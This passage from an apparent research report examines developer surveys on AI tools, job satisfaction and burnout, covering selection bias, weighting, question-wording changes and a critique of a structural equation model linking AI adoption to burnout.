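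DORA could check this quite easily by repeating both analyses with only the general question about reliance on AI, which both surveys included with slightly different wording. If the association with valuable work still changed from negative to positive, adaptation would be a much more convincing explanation. Until then, the two surveys don't show that AI began to give developers more time for valuable work between 2024 and 2025. They also can't show whether the original puzzle persisted, because the 2025 outcomes did not include job satisfaction.

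The 2025 results also provide little evidence about supervisory work, because 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode. Coding agents have since become common, but DORA doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of the survey. Its May 2026 report, discussed in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), is about return on investment. Harvey's QCon London talk, *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), still presented the 2025 research.

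Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveyed developers more recently, in 2026. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The share who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The friction figure comes from asking developers what change they perceived, but it agrees with DORA's finding that AI had not made work much smoother.

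### Which tasks developers want to hand over

DORA asks about valuable work as a whole, so its question cannot show which tasks grew or shrank. In July 2025, Microsoft researchers emailed 8,000 of the company's developers a survey that asked about different kinds of task separately, and 860 took part. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) used the survey to study how developers judged each kind of task and whether those judgements affected their openness to AI. For each kind, respondents also described where they most wanted AI to help, what they did not want it to handle, and why. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) used the same answers to identify 22 AI systems that developers wanted built.

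For a study of purpose, the most useful question is why developers would or wouldn't delegate a task. One developer may refuse to hand over testing because AI tools do it badly, and another because working out how to break a program is the best part of the job. Better tools would remove the first objection but not the second, and a company that ignored the second would take away something the developer values. Asking only which tasks people would delegate cannot distinguish the two reasons.

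*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted developers' written answers onto a five-level scale of how much autonomy they would give AI, then related the level to how they judged the task. A scale like this is closer to real work than a choice between keeping a task and giving it away, since a developer may welcome suggested tests but object to an agent that decides what needs testing.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) classified what developers said AI had let them do. Doing the same tasks faster accounted for 45.0%. Automating toil and delegating work accounted for 21.1%, including repairing unreliable tests, writing descriptions of code changes and leaving an agent to code during a meeting. Another 12.7% concerned tasks that people had been able to do but had never started. These answers suggest that DX's description of 2024 is out of date, because AI now takes on some of the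 drudgery as well as the coding. But the study was about what AI had made possible, so it was likely to collect gains and miss losses.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) has a question about enjoyment that is worth reusing. It asked people to think of the last time they used agents to develop software, describe the task, and say how much they enjoyed it with agents compared to without. This still measures perceived change, but a single recent task is easier to judge than a whole job. The survey also asked which tasks people preferred to do with agents and which without. Those preferences are a poor measure of enjoyment, because people may prefer to use agents for tasks they hate.

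Questions about supervisory work need equal care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) divides this work into activities such as understanding changes across many files, monitoring a long task, deciding when to step in and answering an agent's requests for approval. Little research exists on which of these activities developers find demanding. A single rating for "working with agents" would average together activities as different as reviewing a clever solution and approving dozens of requests a day.

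### Calculating the effect of a new mix of tasks

A job can become less enjoyable even if none of its tasks does, as a simple calculation shows. Marek, a hypothetical developer working on a hotel booking system, rates his enjoyment of each task from 1 to 5 and estimates how much of his week it took up before and after his team adopted coding agents.

| Task | Enjoyment | Share before | Share after |
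|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.5 | 40% | 15% |
| Testing | 2.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Review of colleagues' code | 3.0 | 20% | 15% |
| Meetings | 3.0 | 20% | 20% |
| Supervisory work | 3.0 | 0% | 40% |

His average enjoyment is the sum of each share multiplied by its rating:

before: (0.40 × 4.5) + (0.20 × 2.5) + (0.20 × 3.0) + (0.20 × 3.0) = 3.5

after: (0.15 × 4.5) + (0.10 × 2.5) + (0.15 × 3.0) + (0.20 × 3.0) + (0.40 × 3.0) = 3.175, or about 3.2

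Marek enjoys coding as much as ever, but he does much less of it. The shares in this example are invented, but researchers who follow the same developers over time have measured a similar shift from writing code to checking it.

Supervisory work took its 40% of the week from coding (25 percentage points), testing (10) and review (5). The average enjoyment of that lost time was

((0.25 × 4.5) + (0.10 × 2.5) + (0.05 × 3.0)) / 0.40 = 3.8

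This is the break-even point. If Marek enjoyed supervising agents at more than about 3.8, his week would have improved.

The break-even point depends heavily on which tasks the agents take over. Suppose they had taken all of Marek's testing, half his reviewing and only a quarter of his coding. Supervisory work would still fill 40% of his week, but the break-even point would be about 3.1. If he rated supervisory work 3.0, his average would fall only from 3.5 to 3.45. Two companies could therefore introduce the same agent to equally willing developers and get different results.

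The same calculation works for value. If Marek rates the value of meetings 2 out of 5 and everything else 4, his average is 3.6 both before and after, so he finds his week just as worthwhile even though he enjoys it less.

Errors in the time shares can matter as much as the ratings. If Marek remembers spending 40% of his old week on coding when it was really 30%, with the rest in meetings, his true starting average was 3.35 and nearly half of the apparent fall disappears. A researcher should therefore ask people about their last working day, repeat the question on several different days, and ideally start before they begin using agents. It also helps to ask how people would like to divide their week, as Microsoft researchers have done, because someone who enjoys coding may still not want to do it all day.

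The index relies on a task staying the same when its share changes, which is doubtful. The coding left to Marek might be the most interesting part, or it might be the problems the agent couldn't fix. The index also leaves out how many hours he works and how tired he is afterwards. And it covers only the time spent on a task, so it misses the pride that often comes later. Marek might rate his enjoyment of supervising agents at 3.0 and be delighted with the booking system they helped him finish, or he might give the same rating and feel that anybody could have made it. Adding a question about pride in finished work to the task ratings would distinguish these cases.

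## Reading and running large developer surveys

Task ratings like Marek's take patience to collect. Most public claims about how developers feel come from a quicker method, a short question in a very large online survey. Thousands of answers don't make such a survey representative, even though they make it look authoritative.

### Stack Overflow's satisfaction question

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 18,876 people answered its question on job satisfaction. Stack Overflow classed 33% of them as "not happy at work", 45% as "complacent" and 22% as "happy". The corresponding figures in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) were 28%, 47% and 24.5%. In 2024, 20% were happy.

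In these figures, the share of happy developers rose by about four and a half points in 2025 and lost roughly half of that gain in 2026, which left it above its 2024 level. Stack Overflow attributed the rise to better pay for certain roles and the fall to innovation and uncertainty, but both explanations are guesses.

The 2024 result became famous in a misleading form. In *80% of developers are unhappy*, Uspenski told readers that most developers hate their jobs, but the 80% is everyone outside the happy group, including the complacent. In ordinary English, a complacent person is too easily satisfied, which is nearly the opposite of hating a job. Ruth, who likes her payroll work well enough, might well end up in that group. Stack Overflow has encouraged this reading by adding the groups together itself. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes "a combined 75%"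 as complacent or not happy, and the same sum for 2026 gives 78%. Adding the complacent to the happy instead would support the headline that 67% of developers are not unhappy, which would be just as misleading.

Accounts of the 2026 survey also mention burnout. Stack Overflow writes in its introduction, "we don't blame you if you're feeling burnt out", and TechRadar covered the survey under the headline *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026). But the first result Stack Overflow presents is about satisfaction, and lower satisfaction does not prove that burnout has risen. To show a rise in burnout, a survey needs an identically worded burnout question in at least two years.

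The results also don't clearly show that AI is the cause. In 2026, 62% of respondents had a favourable attitude to using AI tools at work. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports 72% for 2024 and 60% for 2025. Attitudes to AI therefore worsened in 2025, when happiness rose, and improved slightly in 2026, when it fell. Three yearly averages can't settle anything about individuals, but they don't support the idea that developers are unhappy because they have turned against AI.

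### Two surveys that ask about burnout

Segal and Rachitsky (2026) repeated a burnout question in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, their second yearly survey for Lenny's Newsletter, which gives advice on products and careers. The share of respondents with "significant" burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7%. That share includes everyone who felt "moderately", "very" or "completely" burned out, and only 26.2% of all respondents chose "very" or "completely". When moderate answers are counted in the same way, 79% enjoyed their work.

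The respondents included founders, product managers, designers, researchers and other tech workers, so the 55.7% figure does not describe developers alone. The newsletter also offers its top-tier subscribers a free year of AI products such as Cursor and Replit. If most respondents were readers, the survey probably overrepresents AI enthusiasts.

Segal and Rachitsky's main claim is that AI has split the workforce into one half that feels amplified and another that feels shaken. They asked people how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals.

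| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified (able to do more, and better) | 49.0% |
| Redefined (the role is changing, for neither better nor worse) | 27.4% |
| Destabilized (less sure where they stand) | 13.9% |
| Diminished (less essential or valuable) | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

About half of respondents were in the amplified group, but only 19% were in the shaken group. The largest group among the rest saw the change as neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

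Amplified and diminished respondents differed by about 1.55 standard deviations in optimism about their careers, which Segal and Rachitsky call roughly three times the gap between founders or executives and everyone else (0.56). The comparison is unfair because the first gap is between the two most extreme answers, one of them chosen by a twentieth of the sample, while the second is between two groups that make up the whole sample. The best predictor of burnout was the quality of people's managers, not AI, though Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents ranked liking their manager only ninth among factors in their job satisfaction.

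Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,463 developers between July and September 2026 and asked, for the first time, which signs of strain they had experienced recently. Of the 4,484 who answered, 66% reported less motivation or interest in work, 60% felt increasingly cynical about their work or industry, and 57% felt emotionally drained at the end of the day.

These shares are probably too high. The published list of answers has no "none of these", so a developer who felt fine had nothing to tick and may have skipped the question. Only 82% of respondents answered it, whereas 98% answered a similar question about workplace problems that did offer "none". If everyone who skipped the question on strain felt fine, the share who felt drained falls from 57% to 47%. Several items are also worded as changes, such as "increasingly cynical", so they measure perceived change.

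Devographics found that 62% of developers had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same as in 2025. A developer who burned out in 2014 will give the same answer every year, so even a bad year would barely change the figure. The unchanged figure is therefore not evidence that AI is harmless.

The overview also describes attitudes to AI as "heavily polarised", reporting 49% positive and 42% negative. The counts published beneath that sentence give 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral. Developers are divided, but fewer than one in ten chose either extreme of the nine-point scale, and over a third chose one of the three middle answers. Job insecurity may also be a source of strain in this sample. Nearly one in ten respondents had been laid off within the previous nine months, and 26% thought they would probably have to change careers within five years.

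### Why a large sample can still be wrong

Suppose Stack Overflow had picked its 18,876 people at random from all the world's developers, and every one of them had answered. The 95% margin of error around its figure for unhappy developers would be

1.96 × √(0.326 × 0.674 / 18,876) = 0.0067

or about 0.7 percentage points. But this formula covers only the luck of a random draw. In reality, the people who see Stack Overflow's invitations decide for themselves whether to take part. Selection bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not, and the formula ignores it.

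A modest difference in response rates can seriously distort a survey's results. In a hypothetical survey, 10,000 developers see the invitation and 2,440 of them are unhappy. If 15% of the unhappy developers and 10% of the rest answer, the survey receives 366 responses from unhappy developers and 756 from others. Unhappy developers then make up 33% of respondents, though they are only 24% of those who saw the invitation. Inviting a million developers instead would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 33%.

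In general, if s is the share in the survey and unhappy people are r times as likely to answer as everyone else, then

true share = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

With s at 0.326 and r at 1.5, the true share is 0.244. The eight-point error is about as large as the margin of error for a random sample of just over 100 developers, provided they all answered.

Nobody knows what r is for the Stack Overflow survey, or even whether it is above 1. Unhappy developers may be more likely to answer because they welcome a chance to complain, or less likely if they are too exhausted for a survey that had 103 questions in 2026. If they were only two-thirds as likely to answer as other developers, the true share would be 42%.

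The direction of self-selection bias is sometimes easier to guess. In an open survey by rechargedaily.co, 68% of respondents said their manager didn't know about their burnout. The survey's web address contained the words "state-of-burnout", so contented developers had little reason to open it and are probably underrepresented.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, limited its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) to people who had used AI in their jobs within the past year, so the report can't describe developers who refuse to use it. Segal and Rachitsky point out a similar gap in their own data, which covers current founders but not those whose companies failed. Nearly every survey of developers misses those who burned out and left the profession for the same reason.

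### What weighting can fix

Weighting makes some answers count for more than others, so that the sample matches the population in respects the researcher can check. Suppose juniors make up 40% of a country's developers but only 20% of a survey's respondents, and that 45% of the juniors and 30% of the seniors in the survey are unhappy. The unweighted result is

(0.20 × 45%) + (0.80 × 30%) = 33%

To correct the mix, the researcher counts each junior twice (0.40/0.20) and each senior as three-quarters of a person (0.60/0.80):

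(0.40 × 45%) + (0.60 × 30%) = 36%

Because the correction gives a few juniors a large influence, 1,000 answers weighted this way are only about as precise as 800 unweighted ones.

Weighting also requires reliable figures for the whole population, which exist for some countries but hardly at all for the world. A more serious problem is that it assumes the developers who answered resemble those in the same group who did not. If unhappy developers are 1.5 times as likely to answer in every country and at every level of seniority, weighting by country and seniority will barely reduce the bias. The researcher would have to weight by unhappiness, which requires knowing the true share of unhappy developers, and that is what the survey was meant to find out.

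Weighting is still worth doing, and comparing subgroups can show how much it might change the results. Among the five countries with the most respondents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, the share who were unhappy ranged from 27% in the United States to 33% in India. Replacing American respondents with Indian ones in a fifth of the sample would raise the overall share by only about one percentage point, so a different mix of these countries is unlikely to explain the four-point rise in 2026.

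### Comparing one year with the next

The 2025 and 2026 surveys used different samples, and nobody has measured how much they overlap. An increase in the unhappy share could mean that developers became unhappier, or that more unhappy developers took part. Responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024, as Uspenski reports, to about 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and the developers who still respond may differ from those who stopped.

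A small shift of this kind would be enough. If developers as a whole were equally satisfied in both years, the willingness of unhappy people to answer, relative to everyone else, would have to rise by a factor of

(0.326 / 0.674) / (0.284 / 0.716) = 1.22

That is quite possible when the number of responses drops by more than a third. The factor for Segal and Rachitsky's rise in burnout is 1.56, so a change in who answered is a less plausible explanation there, though a newsletter's readership can change quickly.

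A stable result can also hide changes among individuals. If a tenth of developers became unhappy after their companies introduced agents and another tenth became happier, two separate samples would show no change. Only a panel survey, in which the same people answer again, can reveal these changes.

Changes to the questionnaire can produce much larger jumps. Stack Overflow reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 2026 answer options described when people trust AI, and the 87% includes those who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Earlier surveys asked how much people trusted AI, and the 2025 version included a neutral option. A developer whose opinion stayed the same could easily have been counted as neutral in 2025 and as trusting AI in 2026.

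Who answers a question matters just as much. Stack Overflow's survey site presents a rise in one-person businesses, from 3.9% to 10.5%, as a move into freelancing and self-employment. But according to its results announcement, the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. In 2025, Stack Overflow described those who answered the company-size question as employed people, so the rise is probably due to more of the self-employed respondents answering that question in 2026.

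Stack Overflow has reported the same trend as both a fall and a rise. Its 2025 survey site reports that the share of respondents who did not see AI as a threat to their job fell from 68% to 64%. *A look back before we look forward* reports that it rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. The second comparison appears in a passage about people learning to code, but 63.6% was the 2025 result for all respondents, so it probably compares one year's learners with the next year's entire sample.

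### Who pays and who is watching

Many of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. Stack Overflow sells advertising and licenses its data to AI companies. Atlassian sells the AI coding tool Rovo Dev, and its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* uses the company's survey figures to introduce an analysis of that tool. According to the article, only 38% of developers saved any time with AI in 2024, and 99% saved meaningful time in 2025.

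Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) prints the answers from both years, which show that the 38% and the 99% are not comparable. In 2024, Atlassian asked how helpful AI tools were in improving productivity, and respondents answered "not at all" (30%), "slightly" (32%), "moderately" (22%), "very" (11%) or "extremely" (5%). The 38% combines the last three answers, so it leaves out the people whom AI had helped slightly. In 2025, Atlassian asked about hours saved, and the 99% is everyone except the 1% who chose the lowest published answer, "less than 4 hours".

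A sponsor's interest affects which questions it asks, whom it asks and which numbers it puts in the headline, although it does not make a result false. Readers should therefore look for the questionnaire before the summary. Surveys of a vendor's own customers need particular care, because people who hated the product have usually left and so are not surveyed.

Another problem is pressure from employers to use AI. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss report on Atlassian's 2026 survey, states that 60% of employees said their use of AI counted as a sign of productivity. Cawley's *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (2026) reports that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI. Segal and Rachitsky found a group, 12% of their respondents, who all said pressure to use AI made them resentful.

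Using AI for show distorts research in two ways. A developer who suspects that a manager will see their survey answers has a reason to exaggerate how much AI helps, which makes the tools look better than they are. A developer who runs an agent only to appear busy also counts as a heavy user, even in automatic usage records. If such developers are unhappy about the pressure to appear busy, heavy use will seem to go with low wellbeing when the cause is how the company measures its staff.

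### How a figure falls from 68% to 26% in a year

In 2025, 68% of developers told Atlassian that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In 2026, InfoQ reported that 26% saved ten or more hours, and Inside IT reported 25%. A change in who answered could explain the whole fall only if people with large savings had become about six times less likely to take part, relative to everyone else, so something else must have contributed.

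The 2025 figure was already implausible. Nearly half of the developers chose 11–20 hours, and 22% chose more than 20. The midpoints of the ranges give an average reported saving of about 15 hours, more than a third of a 40-hour week. Developers gave these answers in March 2025, and in the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers using tools of about the same age felt faster but were actually slower. The survey also had no option for zero savings, so the range of answers may have suggested that large savings were normal.

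The ten-hour cutoff can also exaggerate a change. A developer whose estimate drops from 12 hours to 9 crosses it. If most of those who chose 11–20 hours were near the bottom of that range, a small fall in everyone's estimates would sharply reduce the reported share above ten hours.

The respondents also differed. In 2025, Atlassian recruited 3,500 people from six countries by email, and half of them were managers. The survey's margin of error of 1.66 points applies to a random sample of that size and doesn't account for differences between people who responded and people who ignored the email. In 2026, Atlassian surveyed just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders.

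Part of the fall may be real. In 2026, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, and some may have begun to subtract that time from the savings. This would fit with the 87% who agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, because coding can speed up while the rest of their work does not. Inside IT reports that 72% had more friction in their work than before AI, and InfoQ reports that 28% had noticeably less. Because the two figures add up to exactly 100%, the 72% probably includes everyone who noticed no difference, much as the unhappy 80% included the complacent.

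The most likely explanation is that the 2025 figure was much too high and that developers now consider AI's drawbacks more carefully. Both surveys are poor guides to how many hours AI saves. Atlassian could find out how much the change in the question contributed to the difference between the two years' results by giving a random half of its next respondents the exact 2025 question and the other half the 2026 version.

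### Drawing a better sample

A researcher with a modest budget can do better than most of these surveys by questioning fewer people and choosing them more carefully.

1. Define the population before writing the invitation. "Everyone at these twelve companies whose job is mainly making software" is a usable definition, and it includes people who never touch an agent. "Developers" is too vague.

2. Get a full list, such as staff records, and pick names from it at random. No list of all the world's developers exists, so a broader study can pick companies at random first and then developers within each one. Picking separately from juniors and seniors guarantees enough of both.

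3. Keep the questionnaire short, and leave AI as well as burnout out of the invitation, so that contented and miserable people are more equally likely to answer.

4. Protect the answers from managers. An outside team should hold the data and publish no results for groups of fewer than about ten people. To detect AI use for show, the survey can ask separately how often people used an agent because it helped and how often because somebody expected it.

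5. Spend money on reminders instead of more invitations. If 360 of 600 invited developers answer and 33% of them are unhappy, the true share among all 600 must be between 20% and 60%, depending on the 240 who stayed silent. With 540 answers, the range narrows to between 30% and 40%.

6. Question some of the people who did not answer. Suppose the researcher telephones a random 50 of the 240, all of them agree to answer a single question, and 20% are unhappy. The best estimate for the whole group becomes (0.60 × 33%) + (0.40 × 20%), or about 28%, with a margin of error of around five points.

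7. Publish the full questionnaire, the response rate and the results before and after weighting, and show how far the main figure would move if unhappy people were 1.5 times more or less likely to answer.

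## Testing explanations of burnout with survey data

To look for explanations of burnout, researchers ask developers about their burnout and several parts of their jobs, then work out which answers about the job go with burnout. Feng and colleagues did this using the job demands-resources model and concluded that adopting generative AI "heightens burnout by increasing job demands". Few researchers have made such a direct claim about AI and developers' burnout, and the paper has enough detail for readers to check most of the steps behind it.

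Feng and colleagues emailed people in 56 open-source communities, as well as data science communities and professional groups. They received 688 responses and kept 442 as valid. About 90% of these respondents were men, and 60% had more than ten years' experience. The invitation described the survey's purpose, so people with strong feelings about AI and work had an extra reason to answer.

### From questions to scales

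Researchers cannot observe burnout directly, so structural equation modelling treats it as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that people's survey answers reflect only imperfectly. The method estimates how several latent variables relate to one another. Feng and colleagues measured six such variables.

| Scale | Items | Example or content |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational pressure | 4 | "My performance evaluations depend on how effectively I use AI tools" |
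| Workload | 4 | "I often have to do more work than I can do well" |
| Autonomy | 3 | Influence over how people carry out their tasks |
| Learning resources | 1 | Time, training and resources from the employer to master AI |
| View of AI | 1 | Feeling positive about AI use |
| Burnout | 4 | Manageable workload, exhaustion, loss of interest, job security |

People who score high on one burnout item should tend to score high on the others. To check this, researchers calculate each item's loading, its correlation with the scale as a whole. Squaring the loading gives the proportion of the item's variation it shares with the scale, so an item at the usual minimum of 0.70 shares about half. The job security item had a loading of 0.66, so it shared 44%. Feng and colleagues kept it because dropping it did not improve the scale, whose reliability was an acceptable 0.72.

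They then combined pressure and workload into a single score for job demands, and autonomy and learning resources into one for job resources. The parts of each score don't have to rise together, since a developer can be overworked at a company that doesn't pressure anyone to use AI. Workload contributed more than pressure to the demands score, and pressure's contribution narrowly missed statistical significance once workload was taken into account (p = 0.064).

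### From scales to path coefficients

The software gives every respondent a score on each scale and estimates path coefficients, which measure how well each of the other scores predicts burnout.

| Predictor of burnout | Path coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job demands | 0.398 | 0.313 to 0.483 |
| Job resources | −0.360 | −0.445 to −0.278 |
| Favourable view of AI | −0.246 | −0.334 to −0.148 |

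The first coefficient means that if two developers have the same resources and view of AI, but one has demands a standard deviation higher, that developer's predicted burnout is 0.398 standard deviations higher. The negative coefficients mean that people with more resources, or a better opinion of AI, tended to be less burned out. A developer who is one standard deviation above average on both demands and resources, with an average view of AI, has a predicted burnout score of 0.398 − 0.360 ≈ 0.04, which is almost average.

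The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping. The software draws 442 respondents at random from the original 442, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and estimates the model again. It does this 5,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the coefficients depend on who happened to be in the sample. Like any margin of error, the intervals don't account for selection bias or badly chosen questions.

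The three predictors together account for 39.8% of the variation in burnout scores, and the match with the coefficient for demands is a coincidence. Feng and colleagues reasonably call this moderate. When the model predicts an individual's score, its typical error is about 78% as large as the error from guessing the average for everybody. Accounting for variation in this statistical sense also doesn't show that the predictors cause burnout.

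Feng and colleagues also write that resources and a positive view of AI "mitigate" the effect of demands, but their model cannot show this. In the model, an extra standard deviation of resources lowers predicted burnout by 0.360 at every level of demands. Testing for mitigation would require an interaction term, which would let the effect of demands vary with the level of resources.

### Who reported more pressure

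Separate regressions compared groups of developers on scales that ran from 1 to 5. People whose main work was coding reported about half a point more organisational pressure than people in other roles. Company size was divided into four categories, and pressure rose by 0.41 points with each step up, which makes a difference of about 1.2 points between companies with fewer than 50 employees and those with 5,000 or more. Developers in the largest companies had about 0.4 points less autonomy than those in the smallest, but 0.8 points more access to learning resources. Those with over 20 years' experience had about half a point more autonomy than those in their first five years.

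Neither workload nor burnout differed significantly by role, company size or experience. This shows only that burnout wasn't concentrated in one of these groups, which would also be true if hardly anybody were burned out. It therefore doesn't establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that developers of all kinds experience burnout.

The company size results don't fit well with the idea that pressure to use AI increases workload. Developers in the largest companies reported 1.2 points more pressure than those in the smallest, but only 0.03 points more workload. Large companies may have more people to share the work, so these results don't rule the idea out.

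### What the open answers add

At the end of the survey, 221 people wrote about how AI had affected their work. Many described what the theory predicts. One was "expected to do more now" and was doing more work than before. Others said that cleaning up after AI took longer than writing the code themselves. But some said that AI was optional and their deliverables had not changed.

Several respondents complained about their colleagues' use of AI. One had spent more time reviewing a document than its author had spent writing it with AI. AI tools can therefore add to the workload of a developer who never uses them, and a question about the developer's own use would miss this.

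Feng and colleagues report that the answers revealed no themes beyond those in their survey. But they had sorted the answers into categories taken from their model, which makes other themes hard to find. One respondent described moving "mountains of work" with AI but "losing my passion for the work". That is closer to a loss of meaning than to overload, and extra time might not fix it.

### The missing link between AI use and demands

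The claim that AI adoption raises burnout by raising demands has two links, one from adoption to demands and one from demands to burnout. The published model contains only the second. Feng and colleagues asked people how often they used AI, but didn't include the answers in the model or the regressions.

If both links were known and causal, multiplying them would give the effect of AI use on burnout through demands. If one standard deviation more AI use raised demands by 0.10 standard deviations, burnout would rise by 0.10 × 0.398, or about 0.04. If AI use had no effect on demands, the result would be zero, and if it reduced demands, burnout would fall. A fall is possible, because AI tools that wrote up clinicians' notes reduced burnout in randomised trials described in *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026), a review of 43 studies across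 many occupations.

Feng and colleagues could estimate the missing path without collecting new data. With 442 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13 between frequency of AI use and demands.

Feng and colleagues adapted the workload questions from research on the COVID-19 pandemic, and the two they print don't mention AI. Every spring, when the new tax rules arrive, Ruth would agree that she often has more work than she can do well, and she would have said the same before she had an agent. Since workload contributes most to the demands score, the coefficient of 0.398 mainly reflects a link between overwork and burnout, which a survey could have found before developers used generative AI.

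DORA found almost no association between AI adoption and burnout in either 2024 or 2025. AI use could still increase burnout by raising demands if it also raised resources enough to offset the effect. For example, if it raised both by 0.2 standard deviations, the net change in burnout would be (0.2 × 0.398) − (0.2 × 0.360), which is less than 0.01.

The best argument for Feng and colleagues' reading starts with the pressure questions, which are explicitly about AI. At least one of the demands they cover, being evaluated on the use of AI tools, is new. In the open answers, respondents describe the missing link in their own words. Fang and colleagues' review also includes a study that surveyed 416 South Korean professionals three times and found much the same chain in other occupations. AI adoption had no direct link to burnout but a significant indirect one through job stress.

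Feng and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section than in their abstract. They describe their hypotheses as associations, not causes, and note that people who are already burned out may adopt AI differently. They also acknowledge not measuring trust in AI or perceived productivity, and reasonably call the results a "theoretical starting point".

### Overlapping questions

Even the link between demands and burnout may be weaker than it looks, because the two scales partly measure the same thing. The workload scale measures whether people have too much work, and the first burnout item is about whether their workload is manageable. Someone who is overworked but otherwise well would score higher on both.

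A hypothetical example shows how much one item can matter. The burnout scale's reliability implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between its four items. Suppose the item on manageable workload correlates 0.8 with the workload scale, and the other three correlate only 0.2 with it. If all the items count equally, the correlation between the two scales is

(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / √(4 + 12 × 0.39) = 0.48

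Without the overlapping item, it is

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / √(3 + 6 × 0.39) = 0.26

Nearly half of the apparent relationship would come from asking about workload twice. Feng and colleagues checked that each item was more closely related to its own scale than to any other, but an item can meet that criterion and still be strongly related to another scale. Rerunning the model without the item would show how much it affects the result.

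The overlap predates research on AI. Trinkenreich and colleagues measured burnout at Globant with two items, one about whether workload and stress were manageable and the other about having enough time to meet commitments. They said established burnout questionnaires would have made their survey too long.

Feng and colleagues use the job security item to represent reduced efficacy, but a developer can be excellent at the job and still expect to be laid off. Developers who fear being replaced by AI will probably also dislike it, so part of the link between a poor view of AI and "burnout" may reflect that fear rather than burnout.

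### Common-method bias

All of the scores came from the same people in the same sitting, which can create a false association between scores or inflate a real one. This is called common-method bias. A bad mood can make every answer more negative, some people tend to agree with any statement, and others answer according to what they guess the researcher hopes to find.

General pessimism is a simple example, and it can be treated as a confounder. Suppose the observed correlation between demands and burnout is 0.40, and pessimism correlates 0.4 with each of them. The correlation that remains between people who are equally pessimistic is

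(0.40 − 0.4 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.24 / 0.84 = 0.29

More than a quarter of the association disappears. Pessimism would have to correlate at about 0.63 with both demands and burnout to remove all of it, which is high for one personality trait. Feng and colleagues' coefficient already adjusts for people's view of AI, which probably captures some of their pessimism. So this bias could easily exaggerate the link between demands and burnout, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

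Feng and colleagues report no test for common-method bias in their main text. A popular one is Harman's test, which checks whether a single underlying factor accounts for a large share of the variation in the answers. In *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, Wang and Li (2026) used it on a survey of Chinese employees and got 39%, just under the usual limit of 40%. Passing is weak evidence against bias, because pessimism that correlated 0.4 with every answer would account for only 16% of the variation but could still raise a correlation from 0.29 to 0.40.

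### Other surveys of AI and stress

Meem and Johnson also based their survey on the job demands-resources model, and their respondents described AI as both a demand and a resource. While 80% said AI tools helped them manage job stress, 65% found the pace of development with AI overwhelming, and 52% occasionally worked beyond their normal hours because of the tools. These percentages are very rough, because not all of the 41 respondents answered every question. For example, the published burnout percentages could not come from 41 answers but could come from 16 or 32, so the 19% with frequent or constant burnout were probably only three or six people.

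A newer survey, on which Feng also worked, asked 121 software professionals to describe in their own words an experience in which AI had made their job harder or more stressful. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, found that 59 described AI creating extra work or intensifying demands, while 13 reported no difficult experience. One respondent wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". This is good evidence that the first link exists for some developers. It can't show how common the link is, because people who are asked for a bad experience can usually think of one. Nearly all the respondents also used AI at least weekly, which leaves few light users for comparison.

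Surveys with more neutral or positive questions have produced more favorable results. The more than 500 developers in *The SPACE of AI* reported greater satisfaction and efficiency with AI. Before a field study described in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants mildly agreed that AI made overwhelming workloads more manageable (an average of 3.57 out of 5) and were about neutral on whether it made them feel more fulfilled (2.91). These surveys don't contradict Feng and colleagues, since a tool can make a heavy workload bearable and also be the reason the workload grew. But they make it less plausible that AI adds to demands for nearly everybody.

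### Designing a more convincing model

The most important addition is a measure of AI use, with paths from it to demands, to resources and directly to burnout. Tool logs measure use better than developers' memories do, and *Evolving with AI* (2026) shows that researchers can pair them with survey answers. The logs should cover the whole team, because developers also have to review their colleagues' AI-written code. A short question about whether people use AI by choice would help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of being told to use it.

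Researchers can also measure some of the demands from company records, which show how many code reviews are waiting for each developer, how large the changes are and how often managers have shortened a deadline. A pessimistic developer may exaggerate the burden of a review queue in a questionnaire, but this doesn't affect the recorded length of the queue. Developers still have to report exhaustion and cynicism themselves, preferably on a scale that doesn't ask about workload, such as the 12-item Burnout Assessment Tool. Job security needs its own scale. De Souza Santos and colleagues' questionnaire already separates career insecurity from exhaustion, but it asks about exhaustion related to AI, so respondents have to decide what caused their exhaustion.

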